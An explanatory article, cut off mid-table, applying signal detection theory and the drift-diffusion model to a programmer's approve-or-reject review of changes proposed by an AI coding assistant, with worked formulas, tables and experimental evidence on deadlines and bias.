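# Speed, accuracy and bias in approve-or-reject decisions: signal detection and drift-diffusion models

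## What are signal detection and drift diffusion, and how do they describe an approval?

Signal detection theory and the drift-diffusion model describe mathematically how people choose between two answers on imperfect evidence. Psychologists developed them on simple laboratory tasks, such as judging whether a face has appeared before or which way a field of dots is moving. They can also describe other judgments with two possible answers and two possible states of the world, such as whether to approve or reject an action proposed by an AI system.

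A programmer might use an AI coding assistant, a program that writes and edits code on request. The assistant proposes a change to the part of an online shop that calculates refunds, and the change takes effect only if the programmer approves it. The change may be sound, or it may contain a flaw, such as a rounding step that loses a cent on certain orders. Checking every possible order would take far longer than the change is worth, so the programmer reads the altered lines, forms an impression and presses a key to approve or reject the change.

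### Four outcomes

How the decision turns out depends on whether the item is flawed and on which key the reviewer presses.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed item** | hit | miss |
| **Sound item** | false alarm | correct approval |

A "hit" means detecting whatever the observer is looking for, such as an aircraft on radar. A reviewer looks for flaws, so a hit is a flawed item rejected, and a false alarm is a sound item rejected. Textbooks call the approval of a sound item a "correct rejection", meaning that the observer rightly rejects the idea that a signal was present. The table uses "correct approval" instead because "rejection" is confusing when the reviewer has just pressed "approve". Some studies count the approval of a sound item as the hit, which reverses the rates, so their figures must be converted before they can be compared with these.

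Two rates are enough to describe the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the rate of correct approvals is 1 − F.

Neither rate is enough alone, as an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows. A person studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. The score is perfect, but someone with no memory of the faces who says yes to everything would get the same score. Similarly, a programmer who has approved 25 sound changes in a row could be a careful expert or someone who never looked at the screen. Telling the two apart requires a mix of flawed and sound changes.

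### Two curves and a cut-off

In signal detection theory, the reviewer reduces a change to a single quantity, the strength of the signs that something is wrong. An odd variable name might raise it slightly, and a missing check might raise it a lot. The quantity is noisy, so some correct changes look suspicious and some flawed ones look clean.

In the simplest version of the theory, the strength of the signs of a flaw follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) among sound items. Flawed items have a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right because their signs are stronger on average. The reviewer picks a cut-off and rejects every item to the right of it. Because the curves overlap, any cut-off leaves some flawed items on its left, which are misses, and some sound items on its right, which are false alarms. In this model an error need not be a guess, because a reviewer who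 rejects a sound change may have had a strong impression that it was wrong.

Two numbers describe the whole arrangement. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It captures how well the reviewer tells flawed items from sound ones, whichever answer the reviewer favours. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c puts the cut-off to the right of the midpoint, so the reviewer needs more sign of a flaw before rejecting and leans toward approval. A negative c is a leaning toward rejection. Both come straight from the two observed rates:

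d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. It gives the point, counted in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of a normal distribution lies. Half the distribution lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science prints the formula for c without its minus sign, although the worked example there follows the standard sign. Anyone who computes c from the printed version will get leanings that point the wrong way.)

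The formulas also run backwards. Put the zero of the scale at the midpoint, so that the flawed curve has its centre at d′/2, the sound curve at −d′/2, and the cut-off sits at c. The share of each curve to the right of the cut-off is then

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the inverse of z: it takes a distance in standard deviations and returns the proportion of a normal distribution below it.

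Suppose the programmer has d′ = 2 and c = 0. Then H = Φ(1), or 84%, and F = Φ(−1), or 16%. Out of 25 flawed changes the programmer rejects 21, and out of 25 sound ones the programmer wrongly rejects 4. Now keep the programmer's ability fixed and slide the cut-off one standard deviation either way:

| Criterion (d′ = 2 throughout) | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = −1, leaning toward rejection | 98% | 2% | 50% |
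| c = 0, no leaning | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| c = +1, leaning toward approval | 50% | 50% | 2% |

The programmer in the bottom row approves half of all flawed changes, yet can tell flawed changes from sound ones exactly as well as the programmer in the middle row. The percentage of correct answers doesn't show this. With equal numbers of flawed and sound changes, the programmer in the middle row gets 84% right and each of the others gets 74%, even though they all distinguish flawed from sound equally well.

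The percentage can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it depends on prevalence, the share of items that are flawed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are flawed. The programmer with c = 0 gets about 841 right and misses 16 flaws. The programmer with c = +1 gets about 930 right and misses 50. The second programmer looks better by overall accuracy but lets about three times as many flaws reach the shop's customers.

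The rows of the table are points on a single curve, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), which plots H against F for every possible cut-off. A reviewer moves along this curve when their criterion changes and shifts to a different curve when their sensitivity changes.

This model rests on disputed assumptions, one of which is that the two curves have the same width. Real ROCs often depart from the shape this implies, and researchers then use a variant of d′ that allows unequal widths, or the area under the ROC, which doesn't require curves of any particular shape. A more basic objection is that the evidence may not be continuous. In rival theories, an observer either detects the signal or guesses. This is somewhat plausible for code review, where a programmer may simply notice the bad rounding step or miss it. The main reply is that people asked how sure they are give graded answers,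 as one would expect if the underlying evidence were graded too. A single pair of H and F can't show which account fits a given reviewer, because finding the shape of the ROC takes confidence ratings or several sessions with different cut-offs.

Rates of 0 or 1 cause a practical problem. A reviewer who approves everything has H = 0 and F = 0, and z of 0 is undefined (it tends to minus infinity). The usual correction is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/N and a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of items of that kind. With 25 flawed and 25 sound items, both rates become 2%, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of about 2. This d′ is unreliable because it comes from the correction, and the same record could come from a reviewer who is good at spotting flaws but has an extremely high cut-off.

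### Evidence that builds over time

Those formulas don't include decision time, so an approval after two seconds counts the same as one after twenty minutes. The drift-diffusion model treats the same choice as a process that takes time, so it has to account for both what the programmer decides and how long the decision takes.

As the programmer looks at the change, each moment yields a small piece of evidence for either "reject" or "approve". The programmer keeps a running total of the difference between the two, which Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares to a tug-of-war. Because each piece of evidence is noisy, the total fluctuates even while it tends in one direction.

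That average tendency, the speed at which evidence builds toward the correct answer, is called the drift rate. A glaring flaw gives a high drift rate and a quick, reliable rejection. A subtle flaw gives a drift rate near zero, so the total moves mostly at random. Drift rate depends on both the reviewer and the item. A rounding error that is obvious to someone who has written payment software may be nearly invisible to someone who hasn't.

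The running total moves between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the reviewer decides when it reaches either one. The distance between them, called boundary separation, represents how much evidence the reviewer requires before deciding. When the boundaries are far apart, the noise has time to average out, so decisions are slow and mostly right. Moving them closer together speeds up decisions, but a short run of misleading evidence can then carry the total to the wrong boundary. This is how the model produces the speed–accuracy tradeoff, in which the same person on the same task makes more errors when deciding faster.

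The starting point is where the total stands before any evidence arrives. If it is midway between the boundaries, it favours neither answer. If it is nearer to "approve", approving takes less evidence and rejecting takes more. In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) interpret a shifted starting point in drivers waiting to turn across traffic as a prior tendency to accept the gap, whatever the approaching car is doing. For the programmer, it would be a readiness to approve before the change appears on the screen.

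The last part is non-decision time, which is the time spent on everything except weighing evidence, namely taking in what is on the screen at the start and pressing the key at the end. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) gives typical values of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. The distinction is slightly less clear for code, because reading the lines is also how the reviewer gathers evidence. Only the initial orienting and the keypress clearly count as non-decision time.

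In symbols, the running total X changes over a tiny interval dt by

dX = v dt + σ dW

where v is the drift rate, dW is a random nudge, and σ sets the size of the nudges. The units of evidence are arbitrary, so doubling v, σ and the boundary separation together changes nothing that anyone could observe. Researchers usually fix σ and estimate the rest from the data.

A version with discrete steps makes the parts easier to see. Let the total move one step at a time, with a fixed chance p that each step goes toward the correct answer. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, illustrate the model with simulated walks of this kind, 20 for each setting. The exact long-run results follow from an old formula for gambling problems. If the boundaries are a steps apart, the starting point is s steps from the wrong boundary, and r = (1 − p)/p, then the chance of ending at the correct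 boundary is

P = (1 − rˢ) / (1 − rᵃ)

and the average number of steps is (aP − s) / (2p − 1). Applied to a reviewer, with Ratcliff and McKoon's settings, the formulas give the following.

| Setting | Flawed items rejected | Sound items approved | Average steps (flawed / sound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence (p = 0.60), boundaries 20 apart, start midway | 98% | 98% | 48 / 48 |
| Weak evidence (p = 0.55), boundaries 20 apart, start midway | 88% | 88% | 76 / 76 |
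| Weak evidence, boundaries 12 apart, start midway | 77% | 77% | 32 / 32 |
| Weak evidence, boundaries 20 apart, start 5 steps from "approve" | 65% | 97% | 79 / 44 |

Weaker evidence makes the reviewer slower and less accurate. Narrower boundaries cut decision time by more than half but raise the error rate from 12% to 23% for both flawed and sound items. Only shifting the starting point affects the two kinds of item differently. Misses rise from 12% to 35% while false alarms fall from 12% to 3%, and the reviewer decides on sound items in little more than half the steps needed for flawed ones.

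Changes in a task mostly affect these parameters separately, which supports interpreting them as their names suggest. In the experiments that Myers and colleagues review, people told to work especially carefully show wider boundaries, and people for whom one answer is more frequent or better paid show a starting point nearer to that answer. Harder stimuli and a night without sleep both lower the drift rate. Making people use a single finger for every response lengthens non-decision time.

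This separation is useful because a change in speed can have several causes. Reinhartz, Strobach and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed*, fitted the model to data from 30 young adults who spent 20 sessions judging whether two faces, two numbers or two patterns were the same. Drift rates rose throughout the training, while boundary separation and non-decision time fell mostly in the early sessions. Part of the early gain in speed therefore came from reduced caution, which response times alone would not have revealed. A reviewer who gets faster with practice could be improving, requiring less evidence, or both.

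### Where the models came from

Signal detection theory builds on an idea from 1860, when Gustav Fechner, a founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli), proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lift to the next. An 18-gram weight will therefore sometimes feel heavier than a 20-gram one, and the frequency of such mistakes measures how far apart the two sensations are. In the 1940s and early 1950s, radar engineers worked on the related problem of telling an echo from background noise. In 1954 the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets combined the two lines of work for tasks in which an observer judges one item at a time and answers yes or no, as in an approve-or-reject decision.

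The diffusion model comes from statistics. In 1945 Abraham Wald published a procedure for choosing between two hypotheses by taking observations one at a time and stopping as soon as the balance of evidence was large enough. Psychologists adopted it as a model of human choice. The running balance of evidence is a random walk, which becomes a continuous diffusion as the steps and the intervals between them shrink toward zero (Palmer, Huk and Shadlen, 2005). Under reasonable assumptions, no other procedure reaches a given accuracy in less time on average.

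The early version of the model, with the starting point midway between the boundaries, predicted that errors take exactly as long as correct answers, which almost never happens in people. The modern model grew out of the one in Ratcliff's *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978), in which the drift rate varies from trial to trial. Trials with a low drift rate are slower and more often end in error, so errors are slower on average than correct answers. Later versions also let the starting point vary, which produces fast errors because a total that begins close to the wrong boundary can reach it almost at once. Together, the two kinds of variation account for the usual patterns, in which errors are slow when people are careful and the task is hard, and fast when people hurry or the task is easy.

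### What each model leaves out

Signal detection theory does not model time. It can be used to calculate d′ and c from a reviewer's hits and false alarms at each of two speeds, but it does not explain why the values differ or predict what they would be at a third speed.

Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the diffusion model to single-stage decisions with an average response time below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. In *Modeling response times for two choice decisions* (1998), Ratcliff and Rouder suggest that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts, the first of which fail to produce a decision. The limit has since loosened, and Myers and colleagues note applications to responses of one to three seconds. Bontje and colleagues review 28 publications that apply such models to braking, crossing and overtaking in traffic, where the evidence changes as the situation unfolds. Support outside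 the laboratory is thin, since most of these publications did not test the model on data other than those used to fit it.

The diffusion model plausibly applies to a programmer who glances at a one-line command and presses "approve". A programmer who reads forty lines, opens a second file, then rereads the first ten lines is making a series of small decisions, and there is no good reason to expect a single drift rate to describe them. For reviews of that length, the model is better treated as a source of hypotheses. It seems reasonable to assume that people still stop when they have enough evidence, and how much is enough may well vary with circumstances. But without new evidence, we can't assume that the model's precise response-time curves also apply to these longer reviews.

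### Two meanings of "threshold"

"Threshold" means different things in the two models. In signal detection theory, it is the criterion, the amount of evidence of a flaw that separates rejection from approval. In the diffusion model, it is a boundary, and a "higher threshold" means that the two boundaries are farther apart, so either decision requires more evidence.

The literature does little to distinguish them. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, write of a "boundary or threshold (i.e., a criterion)". *A perspective on neural and cognitive mechanisms of error commission* uses "conservative" for wide boundaries and "liberal" for narrow ones, but signal detection theorists use those words for the placement of the cut-off. The diffusion model also has a separate counterpart to c, which Ratcliff and McKoon call the drift criterion and which is not a boundary.

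The confusion matters most in a sentence like "deadlines lower the reviewer's threshold". If the threshold is the criterion, a hurried reviewer needs less sign of a flaw to reject a change, and so rejects more changes, including sound ones. If it is boundary separation, the reviewer decides sooner and makes more wrong approvals and more wrong rejections. Neither reading means that the reviewer will lean toward approval.

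## What does a deadline do to a decision?

In the diffusion model, a person can meet a deadline by moving the boundaries closer together, but this leads to more errors. Two formulas give the time saved and the accuracy lost.

### The cost of saving time

The formulas apply to an unbiased decision, in which the starting point is midway between the boundaries. Let the noise σ equal 1, let a be the boundary separation, and let μ be the drift rate toward the correct answer, the same for flawed and sound items. Then

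accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−μa))

mean decision time = (a / 2μ) · tanh(μa / 2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. Total response time is the decision time plus non-decision time.

The first formula can be derived from the odds at which the reviewer stops. If half the items are flawed, an item with a running total of x toward "reject" is e^(2μx) times as likely to be flawed as sound. Each boundary lies a/2 from the starting point, so the reviewer always stops at odds of e^(μa) to 1 in favour of the chosen answer. Converting those odds to a probability gives the accuracy.

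The second formula follows from the accuracy, P. The total ends a/2 on the correct side in a fraction P of decisions and a/2 on the wrong side in the rest, so on average it travels (a/2)(2P − 1) toward the correct answer. Dividing this distance by the total's average speed, μ, gives the average time, and 2P − 1 equals tanh(μa/2).

With a drift rate of 1 and time in seconds, the formulas give these values:

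| Boundary separation | Accuracy | Mean decision time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1.93 s | 4.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.36 s | 3.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 s | 2.4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 s | 1.2 |

Each step down the table saves between 0.5 and 0.6 seconds. The first step lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, the next by 7 and the last by 15. A reviewer who starts out very careful therefore loses much less accuracy by speeding up than one who is already quick.

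Misses and false alarms rise equally, so the criterion c stays at 0 throughout. The last step halves d′, even though the drift rate hasn't changed. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, describe drift rate as sensitivity per unit of time, whereas d′ reflects all the evidence the person gathered before answering. A lower d′ under a deadline may therefore mean only that the reviewer stopped sooner. Response times distinguish stopping sooner from a lower drift rate. Halving the drift rate while leaving the boundaries 2 apart would produce the same 73% accuracy and d′ of 1.2, but the average decision would take 0.92 seconds instead of 0.23.

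Narrow boundaries also make a difficult item show up in the record as more errors rather than a longer decision time. For example, a subtle flaw might have a drift rate of 1 and a plainer one a drift rate of 1.5. With boundaries 4 apart, as under a loose deadline, the reviewer catches nearly all of both but takes 0.6 seconds longer over the subtle ones. With boundaries 1 apart, as under a tight deadline, the reviewer takes almost the same time over both (0.23 and 0.21 seconds) but misses 27% of the subtle flaws and 18% of the plainer ones.

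### Evidence that people lower their boundaries

In *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia*, Herz, Bange and colleagues (2022) tested this in 13 people with Parkinson's disease and 15 healthy people of similar age. Participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. On each trial they were told to answer either as fast as possible, with a two-second limit, or as accurately as possible, with a three-second limit. The speed instruction brought the boundaries closer together in both groups but did not detectably change drift rate or non-decision time.

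The design is good because the same people received both instructions in random order. But the sample was small, and the 95% credible interval for the change in drift rate ran from −0.25 to +0.24, so a modest fall in drift remains possible. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the instructions either, which counts slightly against the idea that narrower boundaries cause errors. This is probably because the task was very hard. Only 8% of the dots moved together, and the groups scored about 65% and 75%, so a moderate narrowing would lower accuracy by only a few points, and 28 people may be too few to show a difference that small.

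The patients already had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. In a second session with ten of them, Herz and colleagues delivered short bursts of stimulation through the electrodes at random moments. Bursts in the last fifth of a second before the dots appeared reduced the difference in response time between speed and accuracy trials. The timing suggests that people set their boundaries at least partly in advance.

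Pleskac and colleagues estimated boundary separation under three deadlines. Participants saw a man holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" before time ran out. Estimated boundary separation was 1.36 with a limit of 850 milliseconds, 1.10 with 750, and 1.04 and 0.99 in the two experiments with 630. This order fits the theory, but the experiments differed in their participants, numbers of trials and pictures. The margins of error for the 750 and 630 millisecond estimates also overlap, so the evidence comes mainly from the contrast between 850 milliseconds and the shorter limits.

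The same experiments illustrate how a deadline can turn delays into errors. When participants had 850 milliseconds to respond, race mainly affected their response times. They were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and slower to hold fire when an unarmed man was Black than when he was White. With 630 milliseconds and ordinary street scenes, they more often failed to shoot an armed man when he was White. In the fitted model, both patterns arose because evidence for "shoot" built up faster when the armed man was Black.

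Deadlines also affect which answers are recorded. In two of the four experiments, the software did not store answers that came after the limit. Ignoring the lost answers would make people look faster than they were and inflate their estimated drift rates, so Pleskac and colleagues built the cut-off into the model. Anyone studying approvals that expire after a set time would face the same problem.

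*Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* (Farashahi, Ting and colleagues, 2018) covers the widest range of deadlines, which varied at random from 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. Participants watched red and green dots appear one after another, 20 per second, and reported which colour was more common. A shrinking arc on the screen showed the time left. Answering early brought no advantage, because every trial ran to its full length. Accuracy was about 62% at the shortest deadline and levelled off at about 78% from 2.8 seconds onward.

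Farashahi and colleagues then compared trials with neighbouring time limits on which people had taken the same time to answer. Accuracy was still lower under the tighter limit. The basic model predicts this result, so it does not show that pressure does some damage beyond cutting decisions short. When the drift rate is constant, every decision ends at the same odds of being correct, e^(μa) to 1, whether it took half a second or two seconds. Moving the boundaries closer together lowers those odds, which makes people less accurate at every response time. Simulations by Farashahi and colleagues confirmed that a lower threshold is enough to produce the effect.

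### Do the boundaries close in as time runs out?

So far we have assumed that the boundaries stay fixed during a decision. They might instead start wide and collapse, so that a person needs less and less evidence to decide as the deadline approaches. The reviewer who wanted to be 88% sure at the start might decide at 73% with a second left.

Without a deadline, fixed boundaries are the best policy for items of equal difficulty. Frazier and Yu proved in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that with a deadline, the best boundaries move steadily together and eventually meet. In their setup, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, each further observation a small penalty, and running out of time a penalty of d. After every observation, the decision-maker compares the expected penalty of answering now with that of observing again.

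A reviewer who is 80% sure that an item is flawed has an expected loss of 0.2 if they answer now. Early on, another look adds almost no expected loss and may resolve the doubt. Later, there might be a 15% chance that time runs out during the next look. If d, the penalty for running out of time, is 2, that risk alone carries an expected loss of 0.3. This is more than 0.2, so the reviewer should answer at once, even though the evidence is no stronger than before.

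The proof requires d, the penalty for missing the deadline, to be at least 0.5, because a blind guess between two equally likely answers has an expected penalty of 0.5. If d is smaller, letting time run out can be better than guessing, and the boundaries may move apart.

The evidence on whether people follow this policy is mixed. In most conditions of the experiment with red and green dots, answers given closer to the limit were less accurate, even though they drew on more dots. Collapsing boundaries produce this fall in accuracy because the person stops at worse odds as the trial goes on, whereas fixed boundaries with a constant drift rate don't produce it. An "urgency signal" also produces the fall. *Of monkeys and men* describes this signal as a multiplier that grows over time and magnifies the evidence gathered so far, and treats it and collapsing boundaries as alternative ways of modelling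 the same idea.

Recordings from monkeys are consistent with this. According to *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, Hanks and colleagues found that neurons involved in judging motion became more active during a decision, whichever way the evidence pointed. Under speed pressure, this activity started higher and rose more steeply. In terms of boundaries, the monkeys seem to have started with less distance to cover, and that distance shrank further as time passed.

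*Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015) notes that the simpler fixed-threshold model, by contrast, had passed nearly 50 years of tests, on decisions ranging from consumer goods to eyewitness testimony, without a systematic misfit. A fixed threshold can also produce slow errors if the drift rate varies between trials, as it does in Ratcliff's model. When Farashahi and colleagues simulated this version, it too reproduced the fall in accuracy near the deadline, though models with an urgency signal came closest.

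Fitting the models doesn't easily resolve this. Researchers observe only the total response time, so quite different combinations of non-decision time and collapse rate can fit the same data. The case for collapse is strongest when there is an explicit deadline. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* cites work by Murphy and colleagues in which collapsing boundaries fit people's judgments of moving dots under a deadline.

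The type of time pressure also seems to matter. In a second experiment by Farashahi and colleagues, the reward for a correct answer shrank over time instead of vanishing at a time limit. Accuracy held up until late in the trial at five of the six rates of decline. When the reward shrank slowly, people answered too early, giving up accuracy they could have gained with little loss of reward.

The dispute affects which approvals and rejections to distrust when a reviewer faces a countdown. If the boundaries are low but fixed, equally difficult items lose the same amount of accuracy no matter when the reviewer answers. Decisions made in the last moments are the least accurate if the boundaries collapse.

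### Poorer evidence and fast guesses

Haste may also lower the drift rate. Explanations of the speed–accuracy tradeoff had relied on the threshold alone, which Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) questioned in *The Hare and the Tortoise*. In their new experiment on judging brightness, stressing speed reduced both the amount of evidence people required and the quality of the evidence they gathered. The result held in two leading decision models and in a test that assumed neither. Model fits showed the same two effects in existing data on telling words from non-words and in new data on recognition memory.

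Carsten, Fievez and Duque (2023), in *Movement characteristics impact decision-making and vice versa*, unexpectedly found the same thing. Their 62 participants watched two cartoon bananas grow at uneven speeds and predicted which would end up larger. A bonus rewarded completing more trials in some blocks and being careful in others. Hurrying cut the median decision time from 1,774 to 1,006 milliseconds and accuracy from 86% to 71%. The estimated threshold fell by about a third, from 3.17 to 2.13, and the drift rate fell by more than 40%, from 0.97 to 0.55. Since accuracy depends on the product of the two, the fall in drift rate accounts for at least as much of the lost accuracy as the fall in threshold.

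The task may explain part of this. The difference between the bananas emerges as they grow, so someone who answers early has seen less informative pictures. It isn't clear that this also explains the brightness experiment, though, and it seems safer to assume that hurried people often gather worse evidence as well as less of it. The null result for drift rate in Herz and colleagues' much smaller experiment is only weak evidence against this.

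Carsten and colleagues also found that time pressure on one action can carry over to another. In a separate session, they put no pressure on the decision but required participants to tap a key quickly after making it. Decisions became about 89 milliseconds faster and the threshold fell slightly, with no measurable loss of accuracy. A reviewer with plenty of time for each item might still decide a little sooner because the rest of the job is rushed.

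A more drastic way to save time is to press a key without weighing the evidence, which psychologists call a fast guess. A decision with narrow boundaries still depends on a little evidence, so it is more accurate than chance. A fast guess effectively has no drift rate, and its accuracy depends only on which key the person favours and how common each kind of item is.

Suppose a reviewer keeps the boundaries 2 apart but guesses on 40% of items, choosing approve and reject equally often. With equal numbers of flawed and sound items, overall accuracy falls from 88% to 73%, the same as for a reviewer who weighs every item with boundaries 1 apart. Even if guesses take no time, the guesser averages 0.46 seconds per decision, while the other reviewer averages 0.23. Weighing every item briefly is therefore a much better use of time than weighing some fully and guessing on the rest.

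Sorting answers by speed distinguishes the two habits. The guesser has a cluster of very quick answers that are right half the time, followed by slower ones that are right 88% of the time. A reviewer with narrow boundaries has no such cluster. Quick answers suggest guessing only if they are no better than chance, since an experienced programmer may recognise a familiar command almost instantly.

Guessing can also bias decisions toward approval or rejection, which narrower boundaries do not. If the same reviewer presses "approve" whenever they guess, overall accuracy is still 73%, but misses rise to 47% and false alarms fall to 7%.

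### Hurrying and being fast are different things

The speed–accuracy tradeoff describes what happens when one person speeds up. Fast people don't necessarily make more errors than slow people, because people differ in drift rate as well as in boundary separation. A high drift rate can make someone both quick and accurate, whereas narrow boundaries make someone quick but error-prone.

The Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?* has an example with three imaginary people who search for an English pea among sugar snap peas. Amy is the fastest and least accurate, while Rich and George are equally accurate but Rich is faster. Rich clearly beats George, but it's hard to rank Amy by eye. Working the two formulas backwards gives an answer, if each of them spends 300 milliseconds on things other than the decision:

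| | Mean response time | Accuracy | Drift rate | Boundary separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 422 ms | 88% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Rich | 467 ms | 95% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| George | 517 ms | 95% | 2.5 | 1.2 |

On these figures, Amy and George are equally good at spotting the pea, but George is more careful. Rich is better than both. The ranking depends on the assumed non-decision time. If it is 200 milliseconds, George is somewhat better than Amy.

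Differences between people can resemble the speed–accuracy tradeoff within one person. Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025), in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, showed 84 people 40 red and blue dots for a third of a second and gave them up to ten seconds to name the more common colour. Slower people were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.57. People with wider boundaries were slower and more accurate. Those with higher drift rates were also more accurate but not credibly faster, which may seem to contradict the claim that a high drift rate makes people faster.

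The formulas explain why the effect on speed was so small. Average accuracy in this experiment was only 67%, which corresponds to a μa of about 0.7. In that range the total wanders so much that drift hardly affects when it reaches a boundary. Doubling the drift rate would raise accuracy to 81% but shorten the average decision by only about 11%. Drift affects speed more on an easier task. With boundaries 2 apart, raising the drift rate from 1 to 2 cuts the average time by more than a third, from 0.76 to 0.48 seconds. So on very hard items a fast reviewer is probably incautious, while on easier items the fastest reviewer could well be the most skilled.

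This makes it risky to predict the effect of a deadline by comparing fast reviewers with slow ones. If the fast reviewers are mostly experts, speed will look harmless. If they are mostly careless, the comparison may exaggerate the harm, for instance because they also pay less attention. A cleaner test varies the time available to the same people or assigns time limits at random.

A person's caution can also change. Kuroda and colleagues later put their participants in pairs who could see each other's answers as they came in. The member with narrower boundaries tended to answer first, and the pair's average accuracy depended on how cautious that member was when working alone. But in pairs, the less cautious members widened their boundaries and the more cautious ones narrowed theirs.

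### Reviews that last minutes

The time limits in these experiments ranged from 0.63 to 10 seconds, and Kuroda and colleagues' participants took an average of 2.27 seconds even when they had 10. A five-minute code review is more like a series of these decisions than a single one.

The programmer also chooses what to look at. When short of time, they might read every line less carefully, which resembles narrowing the decision boundaries for each line. They might also skip the second file. A flaw in that file then contributes no evidence, however cautious they are about the lines they do read. A single diffusion model fitted to the whole review would probably show the skipping as a lower drift rate, even though the programmer's ability to spot flaws hadn't changed.

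The value of extra time may differ too. Farashahi and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after about 2.25 seconds, even though new dots kept arriving. But each dot disappeared after two seconds, and participants' choices depended mostly on the latest ones. Code stays on the screen and the programmer can reread it, so there's no reason to expect accuracy to plateau at a similar point. It may still plateau once the programmer has checked everything they know how to check.

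Frazier and Yu's argument applies to code review better than the response-time formulas do, because their proof measures time in observations, whether each takes a millisecond or a minute. It assumes that the observations are independent and equally informative on average, which lines of code aren't. The exact shape of the optimal boundaries therefore won't carry over, but comparing answering now with looking again still makes sense. That comparison also depends on what happens when a reviewer misses the deadline. If an unanswered request just waits until the afternoon, lateness does little harm, and a reviewer who is still unsure has little reason to accept weaker evidence as the deadline approaches.

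## How can a shift of criterion be told from a loss of sensitivity?

The miss rate alone can't distinguish a shift of criterion from a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a careful programmer has d′ = 2 and c = 0, and so approves 16% of flawed changes, while two colleagues each approve 50%. One colleague is more lenient, with the same d′ as the careful programmer but a higher cut-off, and the other is weaker, with a lower d′.

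| Reviewer | d′ | c | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Lenient | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Weaker | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |

The difference shows in the false alarms, which here are rejections of sound changes. The lenient reviewer rejects fewer flawed changes and fewer sound ones than the careful reviewer, whereas the weaker reviewer rejects fewer flawed changes but just as many sound ones. *Beyond detection rate* raises the same problem in research on attention, where a falling detection rate can come from either a shift of criterion or a loss of sensitivity.

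The difference also matters to whoever wrote the change, because a rejection from the lenient reviewer is probably right and one from the weaker reviewer is probably wrong. If 100 of 1,000 changes are flawed, the lenient reviewer rejects about 70 changes and the weaker reviewer about 193, and in each case 50 of the rejected changes are flawed.

### Why c can move when the cut-off doesn't

The weaker reviewer has a c of 0.5 despite treating sound changes exactly as the careful reviewer does. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when the curves get closer together.

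Put the zero of the scale at the centre of the sound curve. For the careful reviewer, the flawed curve has its centre at 2, so the midpoint is 1, and the cut-off is also at 1. For the weaker reviewer, the flawed curve has its centre at 1 and the midpoint is 0.5. The cut-off is still at 1, which is now half a standard deviation to the right of the midpoint. In general,

c = k − d′/2

where k is the distance from the centre of the sound curve to the cut-off. It depends only on the false-alarm rate: k = −z(F).

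A higher c alongside a lower d′ therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer has become more willing to approve. The weaker reviewer does approve more often than they reject, passing 67% of all changes when equal numbers are flawed and sound. But this could come from keeping to an old habit, such as rejecting no more than about one sound change in six. To bring c back to 0, they would have to reject 31% of sound changes, which their colleagues might not accept. Anyone who reports c after a loss of sensitivity should also report k or the false-alarm rate.

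### How the two models fit together

In the diffusion model, narrower boundaries lower d′, and a starting point nearer to "approve" raises c. With the noise σ set to 1, the chance that a reviewer approves an item is

P(approve) = (1 − e^(−2μz)) / (1 − e^(−2μa))

Here a is the boundary separation and z is the starting point, measured from the "reject" boundary. This z is unrelated to the function z used to compute d′. The drift rate μ is +1 for sound items, which drift toward "approve", and −1 for flawed ones.

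Suppose a reviewer's starting point is 0.3 closer to "approve" than the midpoint, and a deadline then reduces the boundary separation from 2 to 1. The result depends on whether the 0.3 offset also changes.

| Boundary separation | Starting point | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (midway) | 12% | 12% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 23% | 6% | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.5 (midway) | 27% | 27% | 1.2 | 0 |
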